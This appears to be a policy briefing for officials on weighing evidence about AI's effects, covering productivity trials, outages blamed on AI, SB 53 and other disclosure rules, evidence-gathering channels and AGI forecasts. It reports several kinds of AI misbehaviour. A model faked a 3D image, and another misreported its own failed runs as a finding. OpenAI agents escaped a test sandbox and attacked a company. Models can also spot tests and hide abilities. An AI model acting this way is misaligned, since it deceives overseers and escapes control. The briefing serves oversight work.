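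The trouble was that more developers refused to take part, because they had come to like AI and would have had to do half their tasks without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

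Suppose a developer has ten tasks. AI shortens eight of them from 5 hours each to 4.5, and the other two from 20 hours each to 2. Across all ten, AI saves 40 hours out of 80, or half. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound. Other problems make them harder to interpret. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Officials who read such a trial should check how many people declined to take part and why.

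### Grading AI's work by the standard for staff

An organisation can also give a model some of its own work and mark the result as it would an employee's. In blind grading, the markers don't know whether a person or a model did the work, so they can't be harsher or kinder to the model. OpenAI's GDPval uses blind grading.

AI markers would cost less, but they share the weaknesses of the models they mark. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D image that GPT-5.5 faked. A marker could detect the fake only by opening the project and inspecting the shapes. An AI marker that can't reliably operate the software won't do that.

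In October 2026, Epoch AI's staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and marked the results by hand (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still consider this a fail, because a person has to find and fix every mistake. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

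In Epoch AI's second round, published on 17 November, none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an office should not rely on a model to judge its own drafts.

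If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in six weeks. The remaining requirements may be the hardest, so full automation could take longer than another six weeks. But use can change abruptly once a model meets all the requirements. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step.

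The results come from one small research organisation, and a ministry's work may be easier or harder for AI. The ministry can find out by testing AI on tasks that staff do regularly and retesting as models improve, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* advises. Old briefings would make good test material, especially unpublished ones that could not have been in any model's training data.

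### Surveys, usage data and labour statistics

Surveys can cover far more people than trials. Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week.

Seven hours is about 17% of a 40-hour week. If the scientists misjudged their speed as badly as the developers in METR's first trial did, the whole saving would disappear. There is no evidence that they did, but an official should report the seven hours as the scientists' own estimate. Google also sells AI tools, which is another reason to want independent confirmation.

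The survey's finding about untested ideas is more useful. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes the same bottleneck. Google DeepMind was also one of the organisations behind the survey, so this adds little independent support.

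People can adopt AI tools well before they are confident in the results. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, up from 37% the year before. Only 27% thought they had adequate training, and only 22% of US respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

Usage data avoid errors of memory. In early 2026, for example, Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes that programmers saved on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. But this figure counts a trivial correction the same as an important new feature, and misses code that people copied from a chatbot.

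Labour statistics can miss large effects on a single occupation. If 2% of workers are in an occupation and AI removes a tenth of those jobs, total employment falls by 0.2%, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary fluctuation. A labour ministry should therefore look at exposed occupations separately, and by age, because the early signs of falling demand were among people starting their careers. Even then, it has to rule out other causes, such as high interest rates or earlier overhiring.

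### Careful studies describe old models

A good trial takes months to recruit people, collect data and analyse the results, and companies release new models in that time. METR's second trial began in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. By December 2026, even the newest data from the first trial were almost 18 months old. At the two doubling times METR has reported, 131 days and about 3.6 months, the time horizons of the best models would have grown 18- to 32-fold in 18 months. Epoch AI's October test was much quicker, but newer versions of both leading models were available within six weeks.

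Relying on the first paper to appear is also risky. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT posted a preprint about AI's effect on scientific research. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) discussed it the following April. Sixteen days after the article was published, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research, and Quanta added a note saying so.

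A workable rule for older studies is to keep their findings about people and methods, and to treat their findings about models as dated. METR's evidence that people misjudge their own speed is still useful, although the size of the error may have changed. So is the warning that enthusiastic users drop out of trials. The 19% slowdown METR measured does not apply to today's tools, and its later data suggest that AI was probably speeding people up within a year.

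Evidence that a model can do a task also stays valid longer than evidence that it can't, because a task that a model failed in 2025 may be easy for its successors. A briefing that cites a study should give the date of the data and the models, and say what kind of people took part. If there is no newer study, the briefing should say that the current effect is unknown.

### How quickly effects follow capability

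In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

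Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think analysts should then ask whether drug testing itself could be made faster. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents.

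The scientists' growing backlogs fit this view. If it is right, a labour ministry has more time to prepare than benchmark scores suggest, and should closely track how fast employers reorganise work.

But AI can have some effects even if hardly anyone changes how they work. One researcher with a capable model can find a flaw in software that millions of organisations use. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a jump in disclosed software flaws after Claude Mythos arrived. In October, security researchers who had used OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. A month later, the start-up Calif said AI had helped it find a flaw in Java, which many large companies depend on.

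Fixing the flaws takes much longer, because every affected organisation has to install the update. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle with ageing computer systems as AI keeps finding serious vulnerabilities. Kapoor and colleagues are therefore right about the defenders, whose slow updates give attackers more time. Kapoor and colleagues also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

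To judge how soon an effect of AI might arrive, an official can ask how many people would first have to change what they do. Raising productivity across a health service requires thousands of managers and doctors to work differently. An attack on one of its hospitals could come sooner because it requires only a small group with a suitable model.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a series of technical failures disrupted email, banking and air travel in the United States and beyond, and many people blamed AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a report for the Associated Press, collected the explanations available at the time:

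| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Evidence of a role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer | Microsoft said AI was not the cause |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction | None established |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware systems | None in the bank's explanation |
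| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | None established |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Failure during scheduled maintenance | Indirect: the director of national intelligence blamed repairs prompted by the PHP flaws |

United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott also had problems that week. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures.

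Some headlines went much further. On 17 November, a Fortune headline described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". The next day, also in Fortune, Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that fixes for flaws found by AI had caused some of the failures. Tangermann (2026) gives the same explanation in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, whose text is far more modest than its title.

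Much of this coverage also relied on a single Washington Sun report of what banks and the NSA had told Congress. Tangermann, Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, all drew on it, so an analyst should count them as one source. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) provides separate support. It reports that the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent banking glitches on security updates made in response to AI. Moynihan is a named source with direct knowledge, though a bank may prefer this explanation to admitting that it tested an update badly.

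Mathis also repeats the claim that most of the failures came from fixes for flaws that AI had found. The public explanations support this for the NSA and perhaps for some banks, but not for Microsoft, Apple or the aviation network.

The timing may have been a coincidence. Seven large organisations had failures in seven days. If such failures happen independently and average two a week, the chance of seven or more in a given week is 0.45% (using the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random events), or about once every four years. If they average one a week, it would happen about once every 230 years. Anyone who calls the cluster suspicious therefore needs to know how often such failures normally happen. The count may also be inflated, because after Microsoft's outage, journalists had more reason to report problems they would usually have ignored.

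Before repeating that AI caused an incident, an official can take these steps:

1. Write down what the claim means. An AI system may have malfunctioned, an attacker may have used AI, AI may have written faulty code, or people may have made a mistake while fixing a flaw that AI had found.
2. Find the affected organisation's own explanation, and trace press reports to their original source.
3. Ask for each step between the AI and the failure, and whether the failure would probably have happened without AI.
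4. Record the cause as unknown until there is enough evidence, and check again when the organisation publishes a technical review.

A breach of an unclassified CIA system, reported later in November, shows why the last step matters. An anonymous source told the Associated Press that it was a cyberattack, but it was not clear who was responsible. An incident record should therefore list the breach without attributing it to AI. Mandatory reporting would help fill such gaps.

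Correctly identifying the cause of an incident can change what a government does. If an AI system had malfunctioned, officials might restrict its use. That would not have prevented the NSA's outage, where the right response was to test updates better and have a way to reverse them. The health ministry faces the same problem when it shortens the deadline for hospitals to install security updates, because this gives attackers less time but also gives hospitals less time to discover that an update will shut down their own systems.

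## Obtaining evidence that companies do not publish

An incident record can include only what the people involved disclose, and AI companies still mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. Waiting for public evidence also delays the government's response. If the health ministry learned of a dangerous ability before a company released the model, it could warn hospitals before criminals had anything similar. Governments have six main ways to get evidence that the public can't see, and companies can limit all of them.

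| Channel | What it yields | How soon | Who may see it | How a company can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | Test results, sometimes for unreleased models or with safeguards off | Weeks before release to months after | The evaluator and selected officials, then the public if it publishes | Refuse access or allow too little time |
| Legal disclosure duties | Safety policies, summaries of tests and risks | At release, or every few months | The public, or only a state office | Redact, or write in general terms |
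| Incident reports | What went wrong and when | Hours to weeks after discovery | Usually a state office | Decide that the event falls outside the definition |
| Independent reviewers | Internal data, logs and interviews | Weeks to months | The reviewers, then the public in part | Narrow the questions, redact the report |
| Whistleblowers | Facts that the company has kept back | Unpredictable | Whoever the employee tells | Restrict who knows what |
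| Other governments | Results from evaluators with better access | Days to months | The governments involved | Forbid sharing as a condition of access |

### Access by agreement

AISI and CAISI test unreleased models only when the companies agree. No British or US federal law requires developers to hand them over.

An agreement can still give an evaluator much more access than a customer gets. In its December test, for instance, AISI used models with their safeguards off. Officials can also learn the results before the public does. The NCSC, for example, had its advice to British organisations ready when AISI published.

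In the United States, NIST made early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency. On 6 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had signed similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it later took the announcement down, according to CIO Dive. The removal leaves outsiders with less information about the agreements, but it doesn't show that they ended.

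CAISI's assessments from May to July covered the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3. CAISI could have tested these models without anyone's permission, so the published assessments reveal little about what it learns from American companies' unreleased models. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing research.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the centre, part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This might get findings to the president's advisers faster, but it might also give those advisers influence over what the centre tests and publishes.

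### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text, which sets up a voluntary process in three steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
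3. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. It covers only cyber capabilities, and the access period lasts at most 30 days. Most standard tests would fit into that time, but an investigation like METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic would not. Because the access period comes just before a planned release, a model that a company builds only for its own use might never be subject to it.

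The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The government can still download an open-weight model once it is released, but it loses early warning. Early warning matters to hospitals because criminals can download the model the day it is released.

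Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details of the White House framework for testing AI models, which left US allies to guess at them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, check the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI companies.

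Under a separate White House accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and still have no completed audit a year later.

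### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the full text. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

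These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evade human control.

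Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This is the part of SB 53 most likely to reveal information about unreleased models, though developers do not have to send the test results or the model. Summaries are due every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

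Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the original for five years. An official can therefore look for the explanation and ask about the missing part.

SB 53's compute threshold could exclude some leading models, including most of the Claude models released in 2026, if Sam McCandlish's account of their training compute covers all later training. The law would then not require release reports for those models, however capable they are. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

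### SB 53's first year

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked another company, a state official said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

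This is because the definition generally covers an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit such deception. A model that deceived its developer during an ordinary hacking test might still qualify, but the developer is the first to judge whether the risk was great enough.

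Nobody can say how often frontier models escape control during testing. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases. A company that has disclosed none may have had none, failed to notice them or chosen not to disclose them, so counts of public incidents can't show which company is safest.

Compliance with the rest of the law is also hard to judge. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She has written a law on AI auditors and so has reason to stress the need for them, but her remark shows that even a senior legislator could not tell whether companies were complying. The state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 2027.

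Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue. Officials have some reason to take the published documents seriously, because a company can also face a penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

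Pressure to strengthen the law has come from several sides. In August, OpenAI asked for an expanded version of the law, although it had opposed a tougher bill two years earlier (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed that bill in 2024, ordered state agencies to work on new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

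The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. They would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, expand incident reporting, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces them and describes two bills that Newsom has already signed. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The November recommendations are still proposals, so a briefing should not describe mandatory independent testing as California law.

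### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main coverage | What the authorities get | Incident deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ calculations | Published frameworks and release reports, confidential summaries of internal risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | 72 hours |
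| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | General-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Documents on request, and the power to evaluate a model | "Without undue delay" |
| Executive Order 14409 | In effect, but voluntary | Models that the NSA designates | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners | None |

New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's usual one, but it runs from when a developer determines that an incident has happened, so a company that investigates slowly can still report late. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. Officials in any state that borrows from California should first check how its law defines an incident, since a short deadline is of little use if the definition excludes most events.

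The EU has the strongest legal powers of the four. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so it could cover leading models that SB 53 misses. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, which can happen before training ends. The Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, examine the model itself. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion.

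These duties apply when a company places its model on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that an American company uses only for its own research. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

### Reviewers, whistleblowers and other governments

Outside reviewers can see material that companies leave out of their summaries, but the company usually sets the terms of access. After the July incident, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to investigate its agents' behaviour. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, so their report, though good evidence about what the agents did, provides almost none about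 how the company handled it.

METR's study of Anthropic had a different limit, because the company redacted much of the evidence after METR had seen it. Officials should read a reviewer's terms before the findings. The terms should answer these questions:

- Who chose the questions and the period under review?
- Could the reviewers speak to staff without managers present?
- Could the company remove findings or stop publication?
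- Did the company pay the reviewers, or could it refuse them access next time?

Reviewers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to be lenient. Their reviews can still be useful, since METR has publicly criticised companies despite the risk of losing their goodwill. But auditors would be in a better position to report bad news if the law required audits and a public body chose the auditors.

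Whistleblowers can reveal information that a company has kept secret. California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem by chance may not qualify, though the state's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a breach of the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes SB 53's narrow coverage to late amendments. The attorney general is due to publish the first anonymised report on whistleblower disclosures under SB 53 in 2027.

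An office that wants unpublished information from employees needs a secure way to receive it and someone able to assess it. An employee may know only some of the facts or have a grievance, so the office should ask for documents and look for a second source. Even if it can't confirm a tip, it can use the tip to decide what to ask the company.

A government without its own evaluator can ask for another country's results. AISI and CAISI have assessed Kimi K3 together, but testing a downloadable model raises few questions about confidentiality. Sharing results for an unreleased model is harder because the company may have restricted who can see them. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. A ministry in another country should therefore ask the companies directly, and ask AISI or CAISI which results they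 are free to share.

### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offered lawmakers principles based on the idea of "trust but verify", without supporting any particular bill. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that the law should apply this idea by trusting AI companies to design their own safety practices, but requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices so that public bodies can check it. They would leave the design to companies because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and because detailed rules about a fast-moving technology may soon be out of date.

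Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie study, so the two documents are not independent. He has since joined Anthropic. Another of the study's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law. These people know the law well, but some also have a stake in its success.

Critics doubt that SB 53 verifies much. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law produces "disclosure of intentions" instead of verified compliance. The first year supports these critics. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California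 to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The two sides mainly disagree about whether disclosure is a useful first step or gives false reassurance until someone checks it.

Checking costs money, though less than one might fear. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at six companies would take:

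27.5 × 6 × 4 = 660 person-weeks

That is about 14 full-time staff, at 46 working weeks a year. The estimate covers one question about each company and leaves out computing and security, but many governments could afford a staff of that size. Finding 14 people with the right skills who don't want to work for an AI company may be harder.

Confidential evidence can also leak. A stolen report on how a model attacks networks could help criminals, and a leaked training method could help a competitor. SB 53 restricts reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. This secrecy makes companies more willing to share, but it stops the public from checking whether the government has understood the evidence. Publishing the questions, the dates and the names of the companies that answered would allow some scrutiny without exposing the answers.

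Even with better access, a model that recognises a test might mislead evaluators by behaving better than usual or hiding an ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Success at a hard task is still strong evidence that a model can do it, but failure is weaker evidence that it cannot, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that it will behave well in real use. Evaluators should compare test results with records of what the model does in ordinary work inside the company.

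### Ten things to ask a developer for

An office with no power to compel answers can still ask companies for unpublished evidence. A company that finds a full answer too sensitive may agree to give a more limited one, so the table includes a fallback for each request.

| | Request | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A list of internal models more capable than the best public one, with the date staff first used each | The approximate lead in months |
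| 2 | The best internal model's results on the cyber and biology tests that the company last published, with central estimates and ranges | Whether any result is much higher than the published one |
| 3 | At least 30 days for a government evaluator to test that model with safeguards off | The same access on the day of release |
| 4 | What internal agents may do without approval, such as use the internet, change code or start training runs | The most permissive setting in use |
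| 5 | Copies of the internal-use risk summaries sent to California | The date and main conclusion of the latest one |
| 6 | All escapes, unauthorised access and near misses in the past quarter, including those during tests | The number of each type |
| 7 | The share of internal agent activity that monitoring covers, and how often staff have found harmful actions that it missed | The activities with no monitoring |
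| 8 | Evidence of how the model's behaviour differs between tests and ordinary internal use | A description of how the company checks |
| 9 | Outside reviewers' full reports and terms of access | A list of the subjects they could not examine |
| 10 | Notice within 72 hours when an internal model crosses one of the company's own danger thresholds | Notice before the model's release |

The office should send the same questions to every developer and agree in advance who may read the answers. Most answers will rate a D on the scale for company announcements, or a C if an evaluator or reviewer has seen the supporting evidence.

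A company's refusal to answer is weak evidence of danger, since companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. It is still worth recording, particularly if competitors have answered the same question. A good first request is for copies of the summaries the company wrote for California, because they already exist.

The health ministry should prioritize cyber results for unreleased models and early notice of danger thresholds. If a company reports in confidence that an internal model is far better at breaking into networks than any public model, the ministry can bring forward hospitals' preparations without naming the company or the model.

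## Judging forecasts and the people who make them

Even with complete access to unreleased models, officials would learn only what AI can do now. Hospitals buy record systems that last a decade or more, so the health ministry also needs to consider what AI may be able to do later. Available forecasts differ by decades.

### How people produce forecasts

| Kind of forecast | How people make it | What it is good for | Main weakness |
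|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of researchers | Many AI researchers answer a questionnaire once | The range of opinion in the field | Most respondents have little practice at forecasting |
| Expert panel | The same experts and trained forecasters answer new questions regularly and give reasons | Why people disagree, and how their views change | Events can overtake the answers within weeks |
| Prediction platform or market | People submit probabilities or place bets, and the combined figure moves as they do | Clearly defined events in the near future | Some questions attract very few people |
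| Compute-based model | Analysts estimate how much compute an ability requires and when companies will have it | Showing which assumptions matter most | Nobody knows the requirement |
| Extrapolated trend | Analysts extend a line through past measurements | The next year or two | It can't anticipate a break in the trend |
| Scenario | Writers describe one possible future in detail | Testing whether a plan would cope | Detail makes a story feel more probable than it is |

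The trained forecasters are mostly "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier tournaments, mainly on geopolitical questions.

Forecasts made by different methods can depend on the same data. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes the AI Futures Model, which predicts when a company will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than write code without it. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much compute, adjusted for better methods, an Automated Coder would need, so its forecast is not independent of one made by simply extending the trend in METR's chart.

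### How much the wording matters

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be better and cheaper than people. The median answer was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, a milestone known in the survey as full automation of labour.

The questionnaire told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the forecast dates for the two should be close. The 69-year gap between them suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view. RAND also notes that asking about the same definition differently can change the answer by 10 to 15 years.

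The gap is much smaller at lower probabilities. Respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 for all tasks and by 2037 for all occupations. These earlier dates matter more to a planner who doesn't want to be caught unprepared.

More recent forecasts also use different definitions:

| Term | What has to happen | Central date | When people made the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2023 |
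| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | The same for every occupation | 2116 | 2023 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute's panel) | Most panellists agree that an AI on sale outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Spring 2026 |
| AGI (Metaculus, a forecasting website) | One system passes a set of tests that includes robotics | September 2032 | March 2026 |
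| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works alone for up to weeks | Late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 |

The Metaculus date comes from a copy of the question on Longterm Wiki. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the question's definition of AGI for requiring robotics, which lags behind other abilities, while leaving out long projects and new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

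### What the expert panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best current source of expert forecasts because it repeats its surveys and publishes the forecasters' reasons. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists. The others were economists, industry professionals and think-tank researchers, so an "AI expert" here is not necessarily someone who builds AI.

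The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* summarises the April and May 2026 survey that produced the AGI figures. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, but their 50% date was slightly earlier, at 2047.

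A headline such as "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the "if". To get the overall chance, multiply by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

The institute has itself misreported a result. In an earlier survey, it asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that these are different things, since an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would see no chance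 that most would. The institute corrected its report, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### How past forecasts turned out

One surprise is weak evidence against a forecaster, because someone who gives a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated events should expect about one to happen. To test calibration, analysts collect all the events to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance and check whether about a tenth happened. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes such a test of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but showed systematic bias in some very important areas.

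Forecasts about AI have a much shorter record:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% (2022) | Yes, in July 2025 |
| What will the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, be at the end of 2030? | Experts 33% (late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
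| What will the longest 80% time horizon be at the end of 2026? | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 (spring 2026) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027? | Experts 10% (summer 2025) | Yes, in September 2026 |
| What will hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost in 2024? | Superforecasters $4.50 a kilogram, experts $3.50 (2022) | $7.50 |
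| How much carbon dioxide will machines capture from the air in 2024? | Superforecasters 0.32 million tonnes, experts 0.60 million (2022) | 0.01 million tonnes |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 2022 forecasts, which came from a tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. On three AI benchmarks and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

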